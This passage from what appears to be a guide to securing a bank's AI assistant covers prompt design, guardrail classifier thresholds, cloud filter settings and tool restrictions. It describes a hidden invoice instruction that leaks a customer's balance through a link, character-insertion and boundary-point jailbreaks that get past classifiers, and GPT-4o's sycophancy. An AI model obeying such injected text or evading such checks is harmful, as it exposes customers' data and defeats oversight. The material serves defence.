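A firmer prompt may stop the fund recommendations simply by making the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

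d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one stated conditions, and the most detailed one added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing. From the vague prompts to the most detailed, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Those averages correspond to refusal rates rising from 75% to 80% for harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% for harmless ones. The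 choice of model affected d′ far more than anything in the prompt.

These results have limits. The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost. A small model labelled the replies, and a human checker agreed with 68.6% of the final labels in a sample of 105. The prompts also stated one priority at a time, which real prompts rarely do.

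The bank may get better results than this study did. The study's requests came from public tests of general harms, which models learn about in training. The bank partly sets its own line between explaining investments and recommending them, so a prompt that explains that line gives the model new information and could raise d′ as well as lower c.

A prompt can also steer the model towards a more useful reply than a refusal. Prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised the share of replies offering them from 2.8% to 6.8%, and prompts that asked for clarification raised the rate of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. For Finding A, a general explanation of saving and investing would serve the customer better than a refusal.

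### What happens as rules pile up

Teams tend to add a sentence to the prompt after every incident and rarely remove one. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured the harm using 22 simple rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required heading. They combined the rules at random and calculated the share of them that each reply followed.

| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
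|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

Part of the fall was unavoidable, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of rules contradict each other. About 12% of the remaining pairs also failed together more often than their separate failure rates predicted. In one reply that had to follow eight rules, GPT-5-mini wrote in JSON, a data format, as instructed, and thereby broke four other rules. Such failures produce no error message, so the bank would learn of them only from its regression set or from a customer.

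A prompt may need every rule to hold at once, which is much harder to achieve. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of replies with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If each rule had failed independently at the rate implied by the 10-rule result, about 60% of replies would still have been perfect with 80 rules, so the extra rules evidently made the others harder to follow. Changing the layout of the rules, for example from plain text to a table, didn't solve the problem for any model. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

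Most of these rules concern form, and the bank's prohibition may hold up better. In one study reviewed in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a demanding parallel task badly disrupted compliance with requirements about the end of a reply but hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. The review also reports that models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. In a 50-turn test, accuracy fell from start to finish by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several.

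Repeating the rules near the end of the input can reverse some of this. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, repetition raised the share of satisfied requirements by an average of 22.3 points in conversations of up to 20 turns. The bank's application could add a one-line reminder after each customer message at little cost. Guo and colleagues found that this technique made GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of capability. On the version they had trained to follow the ranking, however, such additions improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. Prompt defences that helped an old model therefore need retesting on a new one.

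### The bank's revised prompt

The bank can now rewrite its prompt for Finding A. The new version removes the invitation to ask about anything, defines the forbidden acts and explains why they are forbidden. It also describes a useful reply and includes examples of what is allowed and what is not.

> You help the bank's customers with their accounts, charges and uploaded documents. Be friendly and brief.
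>
> The bank has no permission to recommend investments to individual customers. Do not name a fund, share or provider for a customer to buy, suggest an amount to invest, or judge whether an investment suits them. This also applies to hypothetical questions and requests for an example portfolio.
>
> You may explain what a type of investment is, how it works and what its general risks are. If a customer asks what to do with their money, explain that you cannot recommend an investment, answer any general part of the question, and mention that an authorised financial adviser can help.
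>
> Examples:
> - "What is an index fund?" Explain it.
> - "I have £20,000 in savings. What should I do with it?" Describe the general difference between saving and investing, without recommending anything.
> - "How much of my £20,000 can I transfer today?" This is an account question, so look up the limit and answer.

The prompt has no catch-all instruction such as "if in doubt, refuse", which would probably make the model refuse more harmless questions. Its length, under 200 words, is ordinary. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of deployed agents had prompts shorter than 500 tokens, though a few exceeded 10,000. Agents with long prompts typically dealt with outside clients and needed extensive restrictions.

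The testers then run both prompts on the harmful rewordings and the similar but harmless requests they prepared earlier. The table gives made-up results for the original prompt and two candidate replacements.

| Prompt | Declines to recommend when it should | Declines harmless questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Candidate A | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
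| Candidate B | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |

The two candidates do equally well on the harmful questions, but only candidate B has improved the assistant's judgement. Candidate A's d′ is almost the same as the original's, so it has just made the assistant more reluctant to answer, and one harmless question in ten now goes unanswered. A bank might still accept candidate A for a week if the recommendations were doing serious harm, but it should know that customers will get fewer answers to harmless questions.

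### Letting software write the prompt

A prompt optimiser automates this trial and error. It proposes variants of a prompt, runs each on a set of test cases, scores the replies and uses the scores to propose better variants. Pan and colleagues found optimisers such as DSPy in only 9% of deployed agents, and just one of the 20 teams they studied in depth had explored the idea. The teams preferred methods they could control and interpret.

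Anand and Chattaraj tested a simpler tool, which rewrites a prompt once without trying out variants. In a single request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups the rules by type, merges those that overlap, notes which take priority when two conflict and sets everything out as a numbered checklist. The team can then reuse the result for every customer. Across prompts with 8 to 20 rules, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 percentage points, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed rose by 3.3. The rewrite made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Padding the prompt to a similar length or only reordering the rules had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini, so the gain came from the rewriting.

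Within each provider's range, the largest model also gained less than the smallest. In a smaller test with 20 rules, Claude Opus lost 2.0 points and GPT-5.5 gained 4.0, so a team using a top model is likely to gain little from this kind of rewrite. A team using a cheap model may get a useful improvement for the price of one request, although GPT-5-mini still broke about two-thirds of its 20 rules afterwards.

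An optimiser that searches over many prompt variants adds a risk, because it improves whatever the team scores. If the bank scored only the harmful questions, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to refuse anything about money. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest judging candidate prompts on d′, c and the kind of reply together, but leave open whether a prompt can improve all three at once. The bank would also need to keep its withheld cases away from the optimiser, which can overfit a test set much faster than an engineer can.

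### Releasing a prompt like code

Changing one sentence in a system prompt affects every conversation from the moment the change goes live, so the bank should release prompts as carefully as it releases code. The first step is to keep prompts under version control, which records each change, who made it and why. OpenAI's store of reusable prompts was due to close on 30 November 2026, and the company advises customers who used it to move the text into their application code, where ordinary version control will cover it.

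A second person should review each change, and the team should run the regression set before release. The new prompt can then go to a small share of customers. If the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a day and 1% of them use the new prompt, a fault that appears once in 500 conversations will turn up about four times on the first day. The fault is easier to notice if the logs record the prompt version behind every reply. The team should keep the old version ready to restore with one command.

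A quick change to the system prompt can serve as a stopgap until a faulty model is replaced. OpenAI used one this way in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The fault came from training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had run no tests aimed specifically at sycophancy before the release.

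At xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, changes to the system prompt caused the failures. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

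Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, which had restored old instructions and been live for 16 hours. Its engineers removed lines one at a time to find which ones had caused the posts. One was about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was about reflecting the tone of the post that Grok was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

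Reviewers who checked only the prompt file could have missed the July fault, because the fault entered through other code. The bank's tests should therefore capture the full text the application sends to the model, including everything that templates and settings add, and compare it with the version the reviewers approved.

### Can a prompt secure anything?

Many security specialists hold that a system prompt is no defence, because persistent attackers have beaten most published defences. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on tasks such as keeping a PIN secret. A single attempt succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but the attackers made about 33 attempts per task and eventually broke 36.2% of the tasks. Two changes outside the prompt reduced that share. The extra training cut it to 11.7%, and adding a check on each reply by a second copy of the model brought it down to 7.1%.

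The opposing argument concerns ordinary use. The customer in Finding A wasn't attacking the system and would have been content with a general explanation. Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask something similar, none of them searching for wording that gets around the prompt. If a better prompt cuts the failure rate from 20% to 1%, the bank prevents 1,900 unauthorised recommendations a month with an afternoon's writing and some testing.

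Each side is right about a different kind of failure. For Finding A, it is sensible to make a revised prompt the main fix, and the bank can reuse its definition of a recommendation elsewhere, for instance in a guardrail classifier that takes a written policy as input. For Finding B, a clear policy on abuse helps most when the model has learned to follow it. With a safety policy in the system prompt, Guo and colleagues' trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5-Mini. A determined user may still get the model to produce abuse, but the harm is limited to insults that the user deliberately sought.

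In Finding C, a single successful attack sends a customer's account number and balance to a stranger. The bank should still add the warning about documents, since it takes one sentence and stops some attacks, but it should design the rest of the application on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail to follow it. Users can often trick a model into repeating its system prompt, so the prompt shouldn't contain passwords or access keys, even with an instruction to keep them secret.

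## Configuring guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier can catch a bad reply even when the model has ignored its system prompt. In Finding B, a classifier on the assistant's replies would receive the insults themselves, so it could block them whatever the tester had typed to get them.

### From a score to an action

A classifier usually scores each piece of text in several categories. In an example from AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a single statement is classified as hate with high confidence, violence with medium and insults with low. The product team sets a threshold for each category, and a score that passes its threshold triggers an action.

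The application can block the text and show a fixed message, rewrite the text (for instance, by masking an account number), let it through and flag it in a log, or hold it for staff review. The choice of action affects where the threshold should be set. If a false alarm only makes the customer wait two seconds while the assistant tries again, the bank can tolerate far more false alarms than if each one locks an account.

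The bank's code has to handle each kind of result the filter returns. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure returns an error when it blocks a prompt. When it blocks a reply, it usually returns an empty one with a marker giving the reason, so an app that ignores the marker may show the customer a blank screen. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the model's reply unfiltered, with the usual success code, and records the problem in the response details. Unless the bank's code checks for that record, nobody will know that the customer saw an unchecked reply.

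### When blocking costs less than allowing

Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, C_fp the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable message and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking the message costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, and allowing it costs p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp, which means p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the bank should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it considers a leaked account number 500 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold should be about 0.2%.

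The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Suppose a vendor trained its classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and a message scores 0.9. In the training data, a message with that score was nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. But if only one in every 1,000 of the bank's messages is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the score raises them to 9 to 999. The probability of harm is then about 0.9%. If the bank blocked messages at 0.9 because it took the score to mean a 90% chance of harm, almost all the messages it blocked with scores near 0.9 would be harmless.

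### One harmful message in a thousand

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the bank can choose between two thresholds. The stricter one blocks 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, while the looser one blocks 70% and 0.1%. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each wrong block as 1 and each miss as 10 or 100.

| Setting | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
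|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Looser | 700 | 300 | 999 | 3,999 | 30,999 |
| Stricter | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,990 | 19,990 |

Under the stricter setting, a 1% false positive rate wrongly blocks about 10,000 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only 8% of the blocked messages are harmful, compared with 41% under the looser setting. If missing a harmful message is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the stricter filter does more damage than having no filter.

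The stricter setting catches 200 more harmful messages than the looser one but wrongly blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 45 for each extra catch. It is therefore worth choosing only if missing a harmful message is at least 45 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

In Finding B, a miss means that a user who tried to elicit insults receives them and perhaps posts a screenshot. A wrong block may turn away somebody who needs to know whether Friday's payment will clear. The bank would struggle to argue that a miss is 45 times as bad as a wrong block, so the looser setting suits ordinary abuse. Threats against a named person are more serious, so the bank could set a stricter threshold for that category alone.

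The bank can also filter the assistant's replies more strictly than customers' messages. Microsoft's severity definitions list "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, along with limited hate speech in fiction. Insults and bullying are normally medium. The dialogue for the tester's play might therefore count as low and pass a filter that blocks content only at medium severity or above. Blocking low-severity content in customers' messages would catch more of these requests, but it would also block a customer who types that sentence after an unexpected charge. The assistant has almost no good reason to write it, so blocking low-severity content in its replies should stop few useful answers.

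### Which text to check

Microsoft lets customers attach a guardrail at four points: the user's message, a proposed tool call, the tool's result and the final output. The last two findings show how much guardrail performance differs between these points.

The tester in Finding B pushed for several turns, and a message such as "make the next line nastier" contains nothing abusive. In its usual chat format, Azure checks only the latest user message for the main content categories, so an input filter has little evidence of abuse to act on. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that AWS announced two checks on 29 November 2026 that also use the system prompt and the relevant earlier turns. For now, a check on the replies is the bank's best option for Finding B.

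For Finding C, the natural text to scan is the invoice. Once software has extracted the white-on-white letters from the file, they are ordinary text that a classifier can score. However, the bank's application has to place the invoice text between document tags and escape special characters, because Microsoft's Azure detector for indirect attacks (its name for injections in documents) works on text marked this way. If a programmer forgets the tags, the detector has no tagged document to check.

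On Amazon Bedrock, the bank may have the opposite problem of checking too much text. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that an application may need to check only the user's words, not the system prompt, search results or earlier conversation. The bank's revised system prompt mentions funds, shares and amounts to invest, so a filter for investment advice might well flag it on every request. AWS provides tags for marking the text to check, but they are available only through code, not in its management console.

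Long documents can exceed what a filter will read. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give a limit of 65,536 tokens for the main filters of Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, as of August 2026. Model Armor also scans only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or response. When text exceeds the token limit and the filter finds nothing, it reports that it skipped detection. The bank's code should not treat that result as a pass, because an attacker could hide an instruction behind a few hundred pages of padding.

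A classifier on the tool call would have trouble detecting Finding C, because the assistant normally looks up the customer's balance. Ordinary code can check the address of the final link exactly, so the bank does not need a classifier for that.

Every extra check adds delay and another chance of blocking a harmless task. Microsoft estimates a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds per check. An agent that makes ten tool calls goes through 22 checks if each call, each result, the first message and the final answer are all checked. These checks add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds if they run one after another. If each check has an independent false positive rate of 0.5%, about 10% of harmless tasks will be blocked at least once.

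### Replies that are still being written

Chat applications often stream replies, showing each piece as the model produces it. A filter that checks the whole reply first makes the customer wait, but one that checks each piece may have to classify an unfinished sentence. For example, "With £20,000, you could put" might introduce a fund recommendation or a general explanation.

The usual compromise is to hold text in a buffer, check it and release it in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), agents on Bedrock apply the guardrail every 50 characters unless the customer changes the interval. Longer chunks give the classifier more context and need fewer checks, but the text arrives less smoothly.

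AWS and Microsoft also offer an asynchronous mode, which shows text immediately and checks it in the background. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in this mode. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, but a fund recommendation fits into 1,000 characters, so the customer could read it before the app removes it. For Finding C, late detection may be useless, because a customer can tap a link as soon as it appears.

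In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, streaming cut the average wait for the first token from 3.68 seconds to 0.55. The test checked chunks of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens of earlier text for context, and used a default setting that sends each chunk to the user before checking it. A buffered filter would gain less because it checks text before showing it. Microsoft recommends its buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the bank's chatbot is one of these.

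### Two classifiers on the same text

A team worried about misses may add a second classifier and block a message if either one flags it. If each has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, the results for the same million messages are as follows.

| Classifiers | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,990 |
| 2 | 10 | 19,880 |
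| 3 | 1 | 29,671 |

The misses multiply, since 10% of 10% is 1%, while the wrong blocks nearly add up. The exact share of harmful messages that two classifiers miss is

m₁ × P(second misses | first missed)

where m₁ is the first classifier's miss rate. The second factor equals the second classifier's ordinary miss rate only when their errors are independent, which is unlikely for two products that learned from similar examples. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 harmful messages are in a language or a code that neither classifier can handle, and each classifier also misses 20 of the other 920 at random. Each still has a 90% detection rate. Together they miss about 80 messages, not 10, and the bank may still be wrongly blocking nearly twice as many harmless ones. (False positives can overlap too, in which case the increase is smaller.)

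The bank can measure the second factor by running both classifiers on the abusive replies it has collected and counting how many of the first one's misses the second one catches. If it catches hardly any, the second classifier adds cost and wrong blocks for little benefit, much like the guardrail that produced none of the system's refusals in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Settings on Azure, Bedrock and Model Armor

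The three big cloud services use the same words for opposite settings. On Amazon Bedrock, the levels describe how strong the filter is, so "High" blocks the most. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the levels describe how confident the filter must be before it acts, so "High" blocks the least. On Azure, the levels describe how severe the content must be, so "High" flags only the most severe. Microsoft's documentation adds to the confusion by labelling that setting "most restrictive", although the same row describes the most permissive behaviour. Copying settings from one service to another could therefore produce nearly the reverse of the intended filtering.

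| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels measure | Severity of the content | Confidence that it is harmful | Confidence that it is harmful |
| Setting that blocks most | Low | High | Low and above |
| Setting that blocks least, short of off | High | Low | High |
| Option to record without blocking | Annotate (models only, not agents) | Detect | Inspect only |
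| Ways to add the bank's own rules | Custom blocklists | Denied topics, word lists, text patterns | Sensitive-data templates, exclusion rules |
| Languages | Trained and tested in eight | Three in the Classic tier, many in Standard | Tested in nine |

Severity and confidence are different quantities. A filter can label a remark mildly rude with high confidence, or label an obscure phrase a death threat with low confidence. Only confidence resembles the *p* in the threshold rule. Azure's severity levels are more useful to the bank for estimating C_fn, the cost of a miss, than for estimating *p*.

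Azure customers need Microsoft's approval to disable the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They also need to keep track of which guardrail applies, because one attached to an agent completely replaces the one attached to its model. In Microsoft's example, both guardrails check inputs and outputs for violence, but the agent's doesn't cover tool calls or their results, so those go unchecked.

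Bedrock has the most direct remedy for Finding A. The customer describes a denied topic in words, and the filter tries to keep it out of questions and answers. AWS gives the example of a bank blocking illegal investment advice. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives a limit of 200 characters for the description in the Classic tier and 1,000 in Standard. "Recommending that a customer buy a named fund, share or provider, suggesting an amount to invest, or judging whether an investment suits them" takes about 140. That leaves little room in the Classic tier to say that explaining an index fund is fine, so a bank using that tier should test harmless questions especially carefully.

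Google Cloud suggests starting Model Armor with the High setting for hate speech and harassment, and Medium for injections and jailbreaks. It warns against "Low and above" for general content because that setting may block harmless text. It also advises using separate templates for inputs and outputs, which would let the bank apply its stricter rule to the assistant's replies.

The provider keeps changing the filters that these settings apply to. Google released version 3 of Model Armor's filters in May 2026 and made it the stable version in most regions on 18 September. Templates set to use the stable version moved to it automatically. In most regions, versions 1 and 2 stop working on 17 December 2026. Filter behaviour can also change within a version. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records improvements to version 4 on 12 November, nearly two months after its release.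 These improvements raised detection of injections in documents and tool calls, which helps with Finding C, but any threshold the bank tuned before that date needs testing again.

### Tuning on real traffic

Google advises starting in inspect-only mode, which logs what the filter would have blocked without blocking anything. The bank could run this mode for a week, have staff label the flagged messages, and count how many customers with harmless messages each setting would have blocked.

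Staff can learn much less about misses from the log, because a harmful message that the filter missed looks the same there as any other message it passed. Under the looser setting in the example, the filter passes about 998,000 messages, of which 300 are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 passed messages would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average, so staff would probably find none and might conclude that the filter catches everything. To measure the detection rate, the bank needs a set of known harmful messages, including the rewordings of Finding B that it kept from its engineers.

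By the rule of three, the filter would have to process about 3,000 harmless messages without blocking any to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Ordinary traffic supplies that many messages quickly. Customers can also help if the app lets them report wrong blocks, as Google recommends.

When a particular phrase keeps causing false alarms, the bank can add an exclusion rule, based on a list of words or text patterns, instead of loosening the whole filter. Model Armor has offered these rules in preview since September 2026. Each exclusion could let harmful text through, so the bank should rerun its harmful examples after adding one.

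### Classifiers that read a written policy

Conventional classifiers learn a fixed set of categories during training. These are unlikely to include "recommends an investment without permission", and a bank that wanted to add that category would need thousands of labelled examples. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a label. When the rule changes, the bank can edit the policy without retraining the classifier.

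OpenAI released two such models in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. Both are open-weight, so the bank could run them on its own machines even if its assistant uses another firm's closed model. The bank could use the definition of a recommendation from its revised system prompt as the policy, almost word for word.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on a hard internal test. Each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them.

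| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These numbers understate the accuracy that a bank with one policy would see. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The training clearly helped, because the larger model scored nearly 14 points higher than the model it started from, and the smaller one slightly outscored GPT-5.

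On two public collections of moderation examples, the gpt-oss-safeguard models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 depends on how common harmful items are in the test. If one test item in ten is harmful, a classifier that scores 80% on both parts has a false positive rate of about 2.2%. At the same rates, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the bank's million and wrongly flag about 22,200 others.

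OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The larger model needs a high-end H100 graphics processor. OpenAI recommends a reasoning model where the rule is subtle, examples are scarce, and a good label with an explanation matters more than speed. Finding A fits the first two conditions well, but the delay may be too long for customers waiting for an answer.

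Like any language model, a policy-reading classifier can give different answers to the same text, and OpenAI warns that its reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy. The text under review can also contain instructions, such as a line in an invoice telling the classifier to label it safe. In chat tests where a user tried to make the model say a phrase the developer had forbidden, OpenAI's smaller safeguard model resisted 44% of the time, compared with 66% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't intend these models for chat, but the result is a reason to test the classifier on text with embedded instructions.

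OpenAI reduces the time and computation spent on its Safety Reasoner by running smaller, faster classifiers first and sending it only selected content. In the million-message example, the stricter filter would send 10,890 messages, just over 1% of the traffic, to the slower classifier. If that classifier then confirmed 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the bank would catch 810 harmful messages and wrongly block about 500 harmless ones. The looser filter alone would do worse on both measures. The second stage can't recover the 100 harmful messages that the first stage missed, so the first stage should have a low threshold for flagging.

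### How guardrails do in independent tests

Vendors' accuracy figures tend to overstate how well their products work, partly because public test prompts end up in training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts covering 21 kinds of attack. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. A team choosing from public scores could therefore pick the wrong model, and its own unpublished test cases are a better guide.

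Prompt injection detectors are particularly prone to false positives. In *PIGuard* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Leading detectors' accuracy fell to around 60% on these sentences, where random guessing would score 50%. A bank customer who writes "ignore my last message, I meant the savings account" could set off such a detector, so the bank should include similar sentences in its harmless test cases.

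Attackers can also disguise text in ways that affect the classifier more than the assistant. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that inserted unusual characters or altered influential words. They tried these on six detection systems, including Microsoft's Prompt Shield, and in some cases every attack got through. Cleaning up unusual characters before the check removes the first kind of disguise, but persistent attackers will look for others.

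The vendors' own documentation shows uneven language coverage. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the main harm categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages. Google tested Model Armor in the same eight languages and Korean. Neither list includes Polish, Punjabi or Welsh, all of which a British bank's customers might use. The bank's settings can add to the problem. If its application labels a message as English, Model Armor doesn't verify the language, so French insults would go through a check meant for English.

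### What a provider can build

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of how well classifiers can work when the company that trains the model also builds the guardrail. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, focused on chemical weapons and similar dangers. They had a language model generate many examples of both kinds from this list, then used the examples to train one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. The output classifier updates its score with each token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

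Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built another. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% with the new classifiers. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

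The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), addresses a weakness in judging replies on their own. An attacker could have the model answer in code words that look innocent unless the reader has also seen the question. The new system scores each reply together with the conversation before it. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stage that uses more computing power. Some of the scoring uses probes, which are simple formulas applied to the model's own activations. The combined system needs one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads the full exchange. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, and the paper reports strong protection over more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

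Guardrail classifiers do not give complete protection. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The attack set off a great many flags, so a product team can count flags per account and slow down or suspend users who collect too many. This defence works even with a mediocre classifier.

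The bank can copy parts of Anthropic's method. It can write down what it permits and forbids, generate examples of both, and train its own small classifier without changing the assistant's model. It can also run a fast check before a slow one and judge replies in context. It can't attach probes to a rented model because the provider doesn't share the activations, and few product teams could pay for thousands of hours of expert attacks. The bank also can't choose what the provider's classifiers detect. Anthropic built these to stop people from learning how to make weapons, so the bank still needs its own checks for insults in a play and advice about a £20,000 nest egg.

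## Restricting what the application can read, do and display

A better system prompt and a well-tuned classifier make Finding C less likely, but an invoice with a hidden instruction that gets past both can still expose a customer's balance to a stranger. The bank can limit the damage with ordinary code that controls which records the assistant can fetch, which actions it can take and what the app will show. This code doesn't interpret the invoice's text, so a hidden instruction can't override its rules, however it is worded.

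### Three conditions for a leak

Finding C was possible only because the assistant read text written by a stranger, could fetch private data, and could send that data out of the bank, in this case through the link. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Without the invoice, the assistant would have had no instruction to leak anything. The link would have carried nothing worth stealing if the assistant couldn't look up accounts, and without the link, the account details would have stayed on the screen of a customer who could see them anyway.

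The chance of a leak is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(leak) = P(hidden text reaches the model) × P(model follows it) × P(private data is available) × P(a way out is open)

Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents lowers only the second factor, and never to zero. Even at the 86.8% resistance rate from McCauley and colleagues' support-ticket test, an attacker who sent 20 independent malicious invoices would have about a 94% chance of at least one succeeding. Code that blocks a route out of the application sets the last factor to zero for that route, so further attempts through it gain the attacker nothing.

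The bank can choose which condition to remove by asking what its customers would lose.

| Condition removed | What the bank's code does | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Turns off document uploads | The assistant can't read invoices |
| Private data | Reads documents in a separate session, with no account functions or earlier messages | The assistant can't compare an invoice with the balance |
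| A way out | Shows links only to the bank's own pages and loads no outside images | A tappable link to the builder's website |

The customer who asked "Do I have enough to pay this on Friday?" needs the assistant to read both the invoice and the balance, so blocking the routes by which data can leave the application is by far the least disruptive fix here. An assistant that writes emails for its users would be harder to fix, because its job is to send text to outsiders.

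### Limits on reading and acting

The bank should first restrict whose records the assistant can fetch. If the balance function takes an account number, a model following a hidden instruction can supply someone else's. The function should take no account number, and the bank's server should identify the customer from the login session. The document search should work the same way. This stops one customer's assistant from exposing another customer's records, but it wouldn't have prevented the leak in Finding C, where the balance belonged to the person who uploaded the invoice.

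Developers can also make functions return less information. To answer the question about Friday, the assistant only needs to know whether the customer can afford a given amount by a given date. A function can return yes or no instead of the balance, which reveals far less per call. The balance can still leak if the assistant can call the function without limit, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find any balance under £1 million to the nearest pound. With a cap of three calls per conversation, the answers can only place the balance in one of eight ranges.

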